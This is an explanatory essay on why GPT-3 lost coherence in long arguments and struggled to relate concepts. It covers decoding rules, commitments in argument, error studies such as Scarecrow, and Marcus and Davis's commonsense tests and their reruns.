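# Why large language models fail at sustained argument and at relating concepts, and what this shows about their reasoning

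## How does a language model write, and what does a line of argument demand of it?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible continuation is. It produces new text by repeating this calculation. GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI presented in 2020, could write short news articles that people had difficulty telling from human ones. But Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who introduced the model in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, conceded that its longer passages sometimes lost coherence or contradicted themselves. Some readers took such lapses as a sign that the model did not reason at all. Others blamed its short memory, its training or the way it picks words. To judge between these explanations, one needs to know how the program writes and what an argument requires of its writer.

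### One token at a time

GPT-3 works with tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Common words are mostly single tokens, and rare words are split into several. *The difference between tokens and words* (Cook, 2025) gives the example of "trumpet", which is one token, and "flugelhorn", which is four ("fl", "ug", "el" and "horn"). Different models split text differently, but a token in English averages about three-quarters of a word.

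The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. A separate decoding rule then picks one token. The program adds that token to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back into the model, which calculates new probabilities for the next token. A 1,500-word essay takes about 2,000 rounds.

In symbols, the probability of a whole text of n tokens is a product with one factor for each token:

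P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". Each factor depends only on the tokens before it. The model's calculations could still involve some anticipation of later tokens, because the formula specifies only the inputs and outputs.

The text a model produces depends partly on decoding, the step that chooses each token from the model's probabilities. Suppose a text has argued that buses cannot replace the cars in a city centre, and its next sentence begins "The city should therefore". The model gives 60% to "not", 25% to "ban", 10% to "keep" and 5% to "marmalade" (the numbers are invented, and a real list would have tens of thousands of tokens). The simplest rule always takes the likeliest token. Plain sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. Top-k sampling draws from only the k likeliest tokens, after rescaling their probabilities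 to add up to 100%. Nucleus sampling does the same with the smallest group of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share p. Temperature adjusts all the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares each one and rescales, which favours the likeliest token.

| Decoding rule | "not" | "ban" | "keep" | "marmalade" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest token | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
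| Plain sampling | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 71% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 63% | 26% | 11% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 83% | 14% | 2% | 1% |

Always favoring the most likely text can make a model repeat itself. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) compared rules for choosing tokens on GPT-2, GPT-3's smaller predecessor. They gave it the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search, which looks for the continuation with the highest overall probability, soon got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. Plain sampling turned the unicorns into cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and grew less coherent from there. Holtzman and colleagues attributed this to the many unlikely tokens, which each have a tiny probability but together come up often enough to derail the text. Beam search got stuck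 for a different reason. The model's own output becomes part of the text it continues, and with almost every phrase they tried, each repetition made the next one more probable.

Their remedy was nucleus sampling, which Brown and colleagues used with p = 0.9 for some of their GPT-3 samples. Cutting off the tail removes "marmalade" but makes "ban" slightly more likely, as the "ban" column shows. These rules screen out improbable tokens, but a token that reverses the argument need not be improbable, because "The city should therefore ban" is ordinary English. Taking the most likely token avoids the reversal here only because the model happened to rank "not" first.

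GPT-3 has no separate draft, and the program never changes a token it has already added. A human essayist who finds that the last paragraph doesn't follow can cross out the first, but GPT-3 can only take back an earlier sentence by adding a later one. It can also write out intermediate steps before its answer (a chain of thought). Newer models do this at length in tokens that the user never sees, as OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* explains, but they still produce those tokens one after another.

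The name GPT-3 usually refers to the largest version of the model, which has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Each calculation passes through 96 successive stages of processing, called layers. The model's context window, the longest stretch of text it can take into account at once, is 2,048 tokens. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* puts that at about 1,500 words. The user's prompt and the model's continuation have to share this space. To continue past the limit, the user must drop the earliest part of the text, and a premise from the first page then affects what follows only if a later sentence has repeated it. Even a sentence well inside the window may have little influence on the next token.

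OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, with some from books and Wikipedia. Its only task was next-token prediction, which means assigning probabilities to the next token in a text. Training adjusts the parameters so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. The model Brown and colleagues tested was a base model, meaning it had no further training in following instructions or defending a view. To get an essay from a base model, one writes a title and perhaps an opening, and lets it continue. It may produce an essay, or it may produce a comment thread in which a second speaker disagrees with the first, since the web has many of those. So a reversal may not be a failure of argument if the prompt didn't make clear that a single author with one position was writing.

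### What holds an argument together

An argument, in the definition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021), is a structure in which some parts, the premises, offer support to another part, the conclusion. The step from premises to conclusion is an inference. Here is a small argument about what a city should do:

- (1) A city should not ban cars from its centre unless buses can replace them.
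- (2) In this city, buses cannot replace them. *Depends on (2a) and (2b).*
- (2a) The buses are full by eight in the morning.
- (2b) The depot has no room for more buses.
- (3) So this city should not ban cars from its centre. *Depends on (1) and (2) together.*

(3) doesn't follow from (1) or (2) alone, but if both are true, (3) must be true as well. Philosophers call such an argument deductively valid. A valid argument can have false premises (a cyclist might well reject the first), but adding premises never makes it invalid. A writer who has asserted (1) and (2) can therefore go on for ten pages about air quality, trade and tourism, and (3) will still follow. The writer can avoid that conclusion only by giving up (1) or (2).

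Now suppose someone writes the argument up like this:

> A city should not ban cars from its centre unless buses can replace them. Our buses cannot, because they are full by eight in the morning and the depot has no room for more. So the centre should stay open to cars. Those cars fill the streets around the market with fumes. The fumes are worst at half past eight, when children walk to school. No child should have to breathe them. The city should ban cars from its centre at once.

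Any two neighbouring sentences in the passage fit together, as it moves from cars to fumes, then to children, then to the ban. Researchers on human speech call this local coherence. *Going off the rails*, a study of how brain damage affects conversation, contrasts it with global coherence, the degree to which each utterance relates to the overall topic. The passage is also globally coherent by that definition, because it never leaves the subject of cars in the city centre, but it ends by demanding what it rejected at the start. Global coherence in an argument must therefore mean that the whole text keeps to its facts and its position as well as its subject.

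The writer has dropped a commitment, a claim that the writer must later respect or openly withdraw. The idea comes from the study of dialogue. Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, imagines someone who admits that a witness is trustworthy, hears the other side build a case on that admission, and then says that perhaps the witness isn't so trustworthy after all. Krabbe objects that the other side had relied on the admission and needed it. The reader of the passage above is in much the same position, having accepted (3) because of two premises without being told which of them no longer holds.

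Krabbe thinks people should be able to change their minds. Someone who never retracts anything, even in the face of good arguments, is hardly a reasonable partner in discussion, and someone whose statements turn out to be inconsistent has to withdraw one of them. But withdrawing a statement also affects the argument that rests on it. Krabbe's example is a man who argues that the skating weather will hold because, according to John, the almanac predicts it. Once the man gives up on the almanac, the whole argument is gone, and John's honesty no longer matters. The man may keep his forecast and look for better support, such as a weather report.

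The same applies to the argument about the city. If the writer withdraws (2), perhaps because the depot turns out to have room, then (2a) and (2b) no longer contribute to the argument, and (1) alone doesn't support the conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. It also doesn't follow that the city should ban cars, since (1) only gives a condition for *not* banning them. A writer who wants the ban needs a separate argument for it.

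Krabbe also separates assertions, which the speaker must defend if challenged, from concessions, which the speaker only allows the other side to use. In "The fumes are bad, admittedly, but the buses are still full", the writer grants the opponent a point without changing position. Most good essays contain concessions like this, so a judge who counts every sentence favourable to the other side as a contradiction will wrongly find contradictions in them.

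Many everyday arguments are harder to judge than the one about buses, because their premises only make the conclusion more likely. New information can then overturn the conclusion even if every premise is still true. For example, the fact that cars have brought shoppers into the centre for fifty years is a reason to expect that they will next year, but that expectation no longer holds if the shops move to the ring road. A change of position in the middle of an essay that argues this way may be a lapse or a sound response to evidence, and readers have to check whether the text gives a reason for the change to tell which it is.

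### How concepts relate

Keeping track of commitments is useful only if the writer can tell which claims bear on which, and that requires relating concepts. The most basic relation is category membership, such as a taxi being a car. Members of a category inherit its properties, so if cars take up space at the kerb, taxis do too. Inheritance has exceptions when the general claim is only usually true. Most cars give off exhaust fumes but electric cars don't, so the complaint about the market streets wouldn't hold in a town where all the cars were electric.

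Entailment and contradiction hold between whole claims. One claim entails another if the first cannot be true without the second. For example, if a council keeps every car out of the centre, it keeps every taxi out. Two claims contradict each other if they cannot both be true. These relations often depend on the categories the claims mention. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that "frogs are mammals" implies "frogs are not reptiles". The first claim is false, since frogs are amphibians, but the implication holds because no animal is both a mammal and a reptile. The same entry notes that it would be odd to offer the first claim as a reason for believing the second. To argue, a writer must recognise which claims follow from others and also choose premises that deserve belief.

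Argument by analogy is looser. It holds that if two things are alike in certain respects and one has a further feature, the other probably has it too. For example, if a neighbouring town closed its centre to cars and its shops gained trade, then the shops in a similar town would probably gain as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that disputes over analogies usually concern how alike the two things are. If the neighbouring town has trams and this one doesn't, the analogy fails because shoppers there have a way to reach the centre without a car that shoppers here lack.

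Each step of the car argument depends on relations like these. To get from (1) and (2) to (3), a writer has to see that (2) denies exactly the condition that (1) lays down. If "public transport" replaced "buses" in (1), the step would no longer work, because buses are only one kind of public transport and trams might do what buses cannot. To notice that the last sentence of the bad passage is out of place, the writer has to see that it contradicts a differently worded sentence four places earlier ("stay open to cars"). Someone who gets such relations wrong cannot argue reliably, however good their memory. But getting them right is not enough, because a model might answer correctly, when asked, that those two sentences contradict each other and still write both of them into the same essay.

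## What went wrong when GPT-3 wrote at length?

Some of the earliest complaints about GPT-3's longer texts came from Brown and colleagues, who built it. They reported that these texts could lose coherence and contradict themselves, sometimes repeated a point in other words, and occasionally included a sentence or a whole paragraph that didn't follow from what came before. They also found that ordinary readers mostly fail to notice these faults. They didn't count the faults or specify how long a passage has to be before it loses coherence.

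### News articles that passed as human

Brown and colleagues took 25 headlines, with their subtitles, from the website Newser and had GPT-3 write an article of about 200 words for each. They put three other news articles before each headline as examples, because without them GPT-3 often treated the first sentence of a news story as a tweet and continued with replies. A program selected the articles, so nobody had picked out the good ones. About 80 Americans then judged whether a person or a machine had written each article. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% when the articles came from a deliberately bad model.

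Brown and colleagues also tested articles of about 500 words, based on Reuters news stories, and readers again identified the source correctly 52% of the time. If GPT-3's writing became incoherent after a few hundred words, these longer articles should have been easier to spot. But the readers only had to guess where a text came from, which they could do without checking whether its sentences agreed with each other.

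The article that fooled the most people is a good example, since only 12% of the judgements on it were right. Its headline announces a split in the United Methodist Church, an American Protestant denomination, and the subtitle adds that opponents of gay marriage will form their own denomination. GPT-3's first sentence fits this, describing a new denomination that will be "theologically and socially conservative". In the second sentence, most delegates vote to strengthen the ban on gay clergy. In the third, "those who opposed these measures" plan to leave and found a separate church. The third sentence follows naturally from the second, because losing a vote is a reason to leave, but it contradicts the first, where the conservatives were the ones leaving.

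GPT-3 also got the church's history wrong in the article. It called the new split the second, after one in 1968, but then wrote that the church "was split" in 2016 over transgender clergy. That makes three splits, unless, on a lenient reading, the later "split" only means that members disagreed. GPT-3 was also wrong about 1968. It wrote that a tenth of the members left that year to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church, but that church already existed, and in 1968 it merged with the Methodists to create the United Methodist Church. GPT-3 had a relevant church and the right year but got the relation backwards. Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, noted a cruder mistake about how concepts relate in the output of GPT-2, which wrote of unicorns with four horns.

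Only 61% of readers' judgments were correct even for the article they found easiest to identify as machine-written. The headline was about the actor Joaquin Phoenix, who had pledged not to "change" for each awards event, meaning that he would not change his clothes. GPT-3 took the word to mean personal change. It had Phoenix announce "I can only change myself", and then described this as a promise not to change. Later the journalist Megyn Kelly tells him three times in a row that he can change his mind, and by the end it is unclear whether he is wearing a tuxedo.

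### Essays and stories

A news article has to keep its facts straight, but it doesn't have to defend a position. Essays are a better test of whether GPT-3 could defend one, though the evidence from them is mostly anecdotal.

The best-known complaint is about an essay that the philosopher Raphaël Millière got from GPT-3 on whether AI can be conscious. *Philosophers On GPT-3* (Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, July 2020) collected short reactions to the model from nine philosophers. One of them, Shannon Vallor, objected that the essay randomly reversed its position every few sentences. If she is right, the reversals came much sooner than GPT-3's short memory would explain. But Vallor quoted none of the essay, and she raised the objection while arguing that GPT-3 understands nothing. Her remark also describes only one essay, so it doesn't establish how often such reversals happened.

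A reply that GPT-3 wrote for another of the nine, David Chalmers, is more useful because we can read it. Chalmers has argued that facts about consciousness cannot be deduced from facts about a system's structure. A reader asked him whether GPT-3's size and processing could then be any reason to think it conscious. Chalmers gave the question to GPT-3 and needed two or three attempts to get answers he could endorse, so the reply is better than GPT-3's average.

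In the reply, GPT-3 gave the example of a man named Bob and said one could tell a lot about him by looking at his house. A few sentences later it wrote that, "as I said", all this reveals very little about Bob's state of mind, though it had not said so. It then added a burglary to the example and concluded from it that one can safely ascribe fears and concerns to Bob. It ended by claiming that a structural description is in no way sufficient to determine what a mind experiences.

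Chalmers thought the burglary was the key point because, as he explained in a note, structure can be evidence for consciousness even if consciousness doesn't consist in it. That position is respectable and would reconcile the burglary with the conclusion, but Chalmers supplied the distinction, not GPT-3. A reader who knows the subject can repair an argument like this without noticing how much he is adding, while a reader who expects nonsense will find a contradiction in the same lines. For this reason, Vallor and a friendlier reader might count quite different numbers of reversals.

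The other contributors were also divided, sometimes within a single piece. Henry Shevlin was struck that GPT-3 kept track of conversations and seemed to construct cogent arguments. He also warned that people share the most dramatic outputs, and that anyone who uses the model soon runs into non sequiturs and glaring errors. Amanda Askell, who worked at OpenAI, pointed out that GPT-3 has no stable beliefs from one prompt to the next. It speaks well of science if the prompt introduces the speaker as Sarah, who likes science, and badly if the speaker is Bob, who thinks science is nonsense. Each text sticks to its own speaker, as an actor sticks to a role, so this is not a reversal within a text. But it does mean that a position in a GPT-3 essay comes from the prompt or from the words the model has already produced, not from a prior opinion.

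Literary scholars Elkins and Chun (2020) came to a similar view in *Can GPT-3 Pass a Writer's Turing Test?*, listing sustaining an argument or a narrative thread among the things the model does poorly. In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by its words. Cohen (2020), in *Reopening Time*, quotes their verdict that the models would probably fail if one considered all their output, but would certainly pass if one selected the best of it.

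Elkins and Chun had also trained GPT-2 further on individual authors, and in some of their experiments neither experts nor students could tell its text from a human's. Some students even thought its imitation of Chekhov seemed more human than the original. So a smaller and weaker model than GPT-3 could already imitate a style. Elkins and Chun also found it hard to decide whether a strange line was a mistake or a stroke of genius. After training on the poet John Donne, the model wrote "if being could express nothing, nothing would be more true". A reader can enjoy that line in a poem, but in an essay someone would have to ask what it means and what follows from it, so the model benefits less from the doubt. Elkins (2026), in *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?*, argues that models also still struggle to meet the requirements of a plot.

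Selection is a bigger problem with the most widely read GPT-3 essay, which the British newspaper The Guardian published in September 2020. In it, GPT-3 explained why people have nothing to fear from AI. The model had written eight versions, and the editors combined what they considered the best parts of each, cutting some lines and moving others. In the published essay, GPT-3 writes that it has no interest in harming humans, and later that it will not be able to avoid destroying humankind, because humans will give it misguided goals. This looks like the kind of reversal Vallor described. But the two statements may come from different versions, each consistent on its own, in which case the editors created the contradiction. The editors may equally have removed worse contradictions. The essay is therefore almost no evidence of how well GPT-3 could sustain an argument.

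A bad prompt, on the other hand, can make the model look worse than it is. In *GPT-3* (2020), a blog post on prompts for fiction, the blogger tried four slightly different prompts and printed the first five stories from each, good or bad. Getting these 20 stories took 24 attempts, because four produced something else, such as a summary of a story or a copyright notice. The blogger concluded that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work. That goes too far for the Methodist article, where the model plainly wrote the right kind of text but still contradicted itself. It is a fair objection, though, to any complaint based on one output from one prompt.

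Some failures remain even when the prompt is explicit. Mitch Gordon had GPT-3 continue a story in which Sally is a man, but GPT-3 wrote about Sally as a woman. The name is normally a good reason to expect a woman, but a direct statement to the contrary should override that expectation. We can't tell from one story how often GPT-3 made this mistake, but it matters for longer writing because anyone developing an argument that begins "suppose that" has to keep to the premise even when it contradicts what is usually true.

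### Counting errors in single paragraphs

Nearly all of these examples were chosen because they were striking. The best count of ordinary errors comes from *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021). The researchers had noticed that untrained readers could no longer tell GPT-3's writing from a person's, and they suspected that readers would do better if taught what to look for.

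Dou and colleagues recruited people online and paid each of them $40 to complete a training test. Those who scored at least 90 out of 100 then read the opening sentence of a news story and one paragraph that continued it, without knowing whether a model or a journalist had written the paragraph. For each problem they found, they marked the smallest stretch of text that contained it, gave it one of ten labels, rated how serious it was and explained what was wrong. The researchers called this method Scarecrow. On average, ten readers annotated each of the 1,300 paragraphs, producing about 13,000 sets of annotations and more than 41,000 marked stretches.

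Five of the labels cover language: bad grammar or usage, text that is unrelated to the opening or contradicts it ("off-prompt"), redundancy, self-contradiction, and incoherence. Incoherence is for confusing passages that fit none of the other labels. Three labels cover facts: bad arithmetic, false general knowledge, and violations of common sense. The last two mark jargon and claims a reader would have to look up, neither of which is an error.

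In one of Dou and colleagues' examples, the opening sentence is about the long-rumoured Apple car. GPT-3 began with Apple's talks with manufacturers, then moved to CarPlay, Apple's software for car dashboards. It described Apple developing a Lincoln Navigator, which another company already sells, and hiring the head of product design from the fashion house Burberry to combine software with hardware. The paragraph ends with the name of an Apple conference and a joke about Mondays. Dou and colleagues marked seven problems in it.

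The study compared text from GPT-3 with text from the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters), the largest GPT-2 (1.5 billion), Grover (also 1.5 billion, but trained on news), and human journalists. For each type of error, it measured the average share of a paragraph's tokens that readers marked. All the models used nucleus sampling with p = 0.96.

| Type of error | What happened from the smallest model to GPT-3 | Human text |
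|---|---|---|
| False general knowledge, common sense, incoherence | Fell with training on news and with size | Fewest |
| Off-prompt, grammar and usage | Fell at first, then levelled off before GPT-3 | Fewer than GPT-3 |
| Bad arithmetic | Fell at first, then levelled off before GPT-3 | About the same as the larger models |
| Self-contradiction, redundancy | Rose in medium or large models | Lower |

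The second row matters most for drift. GPT-3 has more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2, but it was no better at staying on the subject of its opening sentence, even for a paragraph. Its sentences made more sense than GPT-2's, so greater size improved what GPT-3 wrote about a subject more than its ability to stay on it.

Self-contradiction seems to have increased as the models got better. Dou and colleagues explain that the smallest model's text was so often incoherent that there was little in it to contradict. The larger models made more claims that a reader could understand, so they had more to contradict, and the rise is partly a sign of progress. The later fall came with the human journalists rather than with a larger model, so these figures give no reason to think that size alone was solving the problem.

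The most surprising result concerned decoding. Dou and colleagues tried GPT-3 with a range of settings, including a frequency penalty, which lowers a token's score each time that token has already appeared:

new score = old score − α × (number of earlier appearances)

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. When GPT-3 always chose the most likely token with no penalty, readers marked more errors in its text than in text from the largest GPT-2. With a penalty, they marked no more than in the journalists' paragraphs. The model was the same in both cases, so anyone who concluded from a bad paragraph in 2020 that GPT-3 couldn't write a good one may have been misled by the settings.

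This finding doesn't carry over to essays. The paragraphs were only 80 to 145 tokens long, or about 60 to 110 words. Dou and colleagues chose that length because several paragraphs are hard to judge and introduce larger-scale errors, and they left longer texts to later work. Their readers could have caught a contradiction within a paragraph, such as the city that rejects a car ban and demands one 50 words later, but not a premise that the writer gives up on the third page.

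The penalty might even do harm at that length. Suppose α is 0.5 and an essay on transport has already used the word "buses" eight times. The penalty is then 4, which divides the word's probability, relative to a word that hasn't appeared yet, by e⁴, or about 55. If the program always picks the highest-scoring token, any new word with more than a fifty-fifth of the original probability of "buses" will now outrank it. This helps in a paragraph because it stops the model from repeating itself, but an essay has to keep naming its subject, and making the subject steadily harder to name could push the essay towards another one. Dou and colleagues didn't test this, and a weaker penalty would do less damage.

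### Short answers in a philosopher's style

GPT-3 could also do well on difficult subjects when its answers were short. A group of philosophers trained it further on the writings of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind, and put the same ten questions to the model and to Dennett. For each question, experts on his work tried to pick his answer from a set of five, the other four of which came from the model. They were right about half the time, well above the 20% expected from guessing, but people who had studied Dennett for years still often mistook the model's answers for his.

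The experiment is evidence against the idea that GPT-3 could not produce anything resembling philosophical argument. It is weaker evidence about sustained argument, because the answers were short and nobody could ask a follow-up question. *Can you distinguish Daniel Dennett from a computer?*, a discussion on the forum Tildes, quotes a warning that the quiz was not a Turing test and that experts who could have talked to the model for longer would soon have noticed that it wasn't Dennett. GPT-3 never had to defend a later answer against an objection based on an earlier one, which would have shown whether it had lost track of its earlier claims.

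### Five kinds of failure

The failures in these texts fall into five kinds, although a single passage can contain several. A reversal is a contradiction about the text's main position, so it has its own row in the table.

| Failure | What happens | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | The text leaves its subject | A paragraph on the Apple car ends with a joke about Mondays | Dou and colleagues |
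| Reversal | The text switches to the opposite position without withdrawing the first | An essay on whether AI can be conscious changes sides every few sentences, according to Vallor | Zimmermann and colleagues |
| Contradiction | Two statements cannot both be true | First the conservative Methodists are leaving to found a new church, then their opponents are | Brown and colleagues |
| Repetition | The text makes the same point again and adds nothing | Kelly tells Phoenix three times in a row that he can change his mind | Brown and colleagues |
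| Non sequitur | A statement doesn't follow from what comes before it | Someone has broken into Bob's house, so Bob must have fears and concerns | Zimmermann and colleagues |

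## Could GPT-3 connect everyday concepts, and were the tests fair?

Brown and colleagues ran GPT-3 through dozens of standard language tests, and it did no better than chance on one that looks easy. In this test, WiC ("words in context"), the model is given two sentences that share a word and must decide whether the word has the same sense in both. For example, "bank" has different senses in "We fished from the bank" and "The bank refused the loan". GPT-3 was given 32 solved examples before each question and got 49.4% right. Brown and colleagues tried several other wordings, and none worked well.

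GPT-3 was nearly as bad at ANLI, a test in which the model reads two pieces of text and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. People wrote the questions in three rounds, trying to fool the language models of the time. In the first two rounds, GPT-3 scored close to the roughly 33% expected from guessing, and in the third it reached about 40%. An essayist has to make the same kind of comparison to catch a reversal like the one in the passage about banning cars.

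GPT-3 handled some other relations well. It scored 92% on COPA, a test of choosing which of two events is the more plausible cause or result of a third. It also scored 65% on analogy questions from an old American college entrance exam, where applicants averaged 57%. One question was to find the pair of words related in the same way as "audacious" and "boldness", and the answer was "sanctimonious" and "hypocrisy".

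Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 did badly at comparing sentences because it reads in one direction only. It has to process the first sentence without taking the second into account. Some other models read in both directions, but Brown and colleagues didn't train one at GPT-3's size, so they couldn't check this explanation. But GPT-3 did well on the analogy questions, which also require comparison. The right answer to an analogy question is a natural continuation of the text, whereas WiC and ANLI require a judgment about the text. A low score may therefore partly reflect a question format that doesn't suit a program that continues text.

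### Juice, flour and a birth in Barcelona

The best-known tests of GPT-3's common sense come from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. OpenAI hadn't given them access to the model, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts in August 2020. Marcus and Davis published the results of all 157 tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). The tests used only about 80 different prompts because Summers-Stay ran most of them twice, once with the model always choosing the most likely token and once with sampling. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

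In one prompt, you absent-mindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice. You have a cold and can't smell anything, but you are very thirsty, so you drink it. When GPT-3 always chose the most likely next token, it continued, "You are now dead." When the teaspoon held bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, the drinker ended up in hospital, and Marcus and Davis counted those three answers as successes. The grape juice answer makes those successes less impressive, because GPT-3 apparently gave the story much the same ending whatever was in the spoon. When its tokens were sampled instead, GPT-3 wrote that the drink with bleach in it "tastes OK", and in one version the grape juice made the drinker very sick a few days later.

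In another prompt, you need flour for bread, but someone has dumped boxes of dishwashing detergent on top of the flour in your sack. Under both settings, GPT-3 wrote that you have to dig through the detergent to get to the flour. When the prompt had potatoes on top of the flour instead, GPT-3 correctly wrote that you would take them out, under the setting that picks the most likely tokens. GPT-3 treated both the potatoes and the detergent as things in the way, and missed that detergent also spoils the flour.

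The third case is about an eight-year-old whose mother was in Barcelona and whose father was in Tokyo at the time of the birth. With sampling, GPT-3 wrongly wrote that the child was born in Tokyo. When it used the likeliest tokens, it wrote that the child was born in Barcelona and raised in Tokyo. It then contradicted its correct inference about the birthplace by writing that the child had never been to Barcelona. Marcus and Davis marked this answer as a success even though they were looking for mistakes.

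One can't estimate how often GPT-3 fails from the totals, which Marcus and Davis themselves call "essentially meaningless". They designed the prompts to be hard. They also tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on some version of GPT-3, and dropped every prompt the game handled reasonably, without recording how many. This selection makes GPT-3 look worse than it was. But the game's version had failed on every prompt they kept, and GPT-3 itself still succeeded in 45% of the tests, so its answers must have depended a great deal on the setup or on chance.

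### Odd prompts and single samples

Some bloggers objected that Marcus and Davis had penalised GPT-3 for continuing strange stories strangely. In one prompt, a restaurant customer without a spoon tries to drink soup using a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the customer ask a neighbour to share his spoon, and Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. But the prompt already described something nobody does. GPT-3 was trained to continue text, and a sensible continuation of an absurd story may well be absurd.

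In *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) made a similar point about a prompt Marcus had written for GPT-2, "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent". Marcus expected "English", since Trenton is in New Jersey, but a later version of GPT-3 continued with "Spanish". Alexander replied that Americans don't tell each other they are fluent in English, so he would have guessed Spanish too. When he asked the model for the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, it answered English.

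Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings to the makers of language models, gave some of Marcus's prompts to people. In one, a defence lawyer due in court finds that his suit trousers are stained, but he has a clean and stylish bathing suit. In GPT-3's continuation, he wears the bathing suit to court and a bailiff shows him to the courtroom. Surge AI's *Humans vs. Gary Marcus* (2022) reports that 6 of 15 people also put the lawyer in the bathing suit, so that choice is not a mistake in itself. But several of those six were clearly joking, and one hoped that the judge wouldn't hold the lawyer in contempt, whereas nobody in GPT-3's courtroom seems to find his clothes unusual.

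The grape juice prompt is also open to this objection, since it reads like the start of a story about a poisoning. Marcus and Davis showed this themselves in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), the magazine article that made the tests famous. When they told GPT-3 that its job was to identify dangerous mixtures and gave it two answers to choose from, it correctly chose "safe", though a guess would have been right half the time. The detergent answer is harder to excuse, because that prompt ends with "So you have to", which calls for a practical next step, and digging through the detergent is a bad one.

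Marcus and Davis anticipated the objection that GPT-3 can get a question right if the prompt is reworded. They replied that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. This is a good reason not to rely on GPT-3 for advice about mixing drinks, but a weaker reason to think that the model had no information connecting grape juice with drinks. Without such information, rewording should help only by luck.

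Asking each question only once is also a problem. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) reports that a critic named Smith asked GPT-3 whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with one's eyes closed, and the answer was yes. He asked three more times and got a question about whether he had a TV, then a no, then a yes. Asking once could have produced any of these answers. Even a model that gets a question right 70% of the time will get it wrong in three out of ten single samples. Marcus and Davis took one sample per prompt, so each failure with sampling shows that GPT-3 could make that mistake but not how often it did. Their other setting gives the same answer every time, but a small change in the prompt may still change that answer.

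More systematic tests suggest that Marcus and Davis were right about how unstable GPT-3 was. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) tested the model with classic psychology experiments on decision-making and causal reasoning. GPT-3 did as well as people or better on problems presented as short stories, but small changes to the stories could cause it to make serious errors.

Davis (2022) admits that he picked the examples in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* partly for their failures. In one, he told GPT-3 that Sally's cow had died yesterday, asked when it would be alive again, and added "Let's think step by step", a phrase known to improve answers. GPT-3 answered that the cow must be buried and a new cow born, which takes nine months, so the dead cow would be alive again in nine months. But when Davis asked *whether* a dead cow named Bess would ever be alive again, it answered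 no. "When" presupposes that the cow will come back, and GPT-3's first answer seems to rest on that presupposition, even though the model could answer the underlying question. Davis also asked how much milk the dead Bess would give in the next week. GPT-3 answered that a dead cow gives no milk, but then gave 49 gallons as the mathematical answer.

### Were there any concepts behind the answers?

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist known for his work on analogy, went further than Marcus and Davis and claimed in 2022 that there were no concepts at all behind GPT-3's answers. His evidence was that GPT-3 gave ordinary-looking answers to nonsensical questions. But nobody had told the model that it could reject a question, and it had presumably learned from its training text that questions are usually followed by answers.

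A user of the forum LessWrong then claimed that GPT-3 could often pick out nonsense questions if the prompt told it to answer them with "yo be real". Davis (2022) suspected that it was only picking out unusual questions, and therefore added a third option, "I don't know", and included several examples in the prompt. GPT-3 rightly dismissed a question about the name of the prophet Amos's pet lobster as nonsense. But it also dismissed the question of whether any Dutch landscape paintings are within a mile of a hot dog stand, which is odd but meaningful, and the answer is surely yes. It answered "I don't know" when asked whether a person can put a tomato on top of a driver's licence and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address.

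Davis concluded that GPT-3 did better than chance but was not reliable, and warned that his sample was very small. His result is some evidence against Hofstadter's claim, because a model with nothing behind its answers shouldn't beat chance. But GPT-3 might have done so by detecting unusual combinations of words, as Davis suspected, which would require much less than having a concept of a lobster. Hofstadter changed his view in 2023, but much stronger models than GPT-3 existed by then, so his change of mind is weak evidence about the older model.

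### The same prompts on later models

Alexander's main argument was that bigger models tend to overcome such failures. According to him, Marcus shows that a model fails at some trivial task and concludes that the task needs real intelligence. Then a bigger model does the task, and Marcus finds a harder one. In June 2022, Alexander took six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed and tried them on a newer version, which he scored at 4.5 out of 6.

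Davis and Marcus responded by running their whole collection again, without the duplicates. The results, from Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, were much less encouraging. The new version had 40 successes out of 80, or 50%, compared with 45% in 2020. That is a gain of about four answers, which could easily be luck. Their three original cases turned out like this:

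| Prompt | 2020, likeliest token | 2020, sampling | 2022, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grape juice in cranberry juice | You are dead (failure) | Your brother gives you a look that stops you drinking (failure) | It won't taste great but is probably fine (flawed) |
| Detergent on the flour | Dig through it (failure) | Dig through it (failure) | Dig through it, then perhaps sift or wash the flour (failure) |
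| Mother in Barcelona, father in Tokyo | Born in Barcelona, never been there (success) | Born in Tokyo (failure) | Born in an airplane (failure) |

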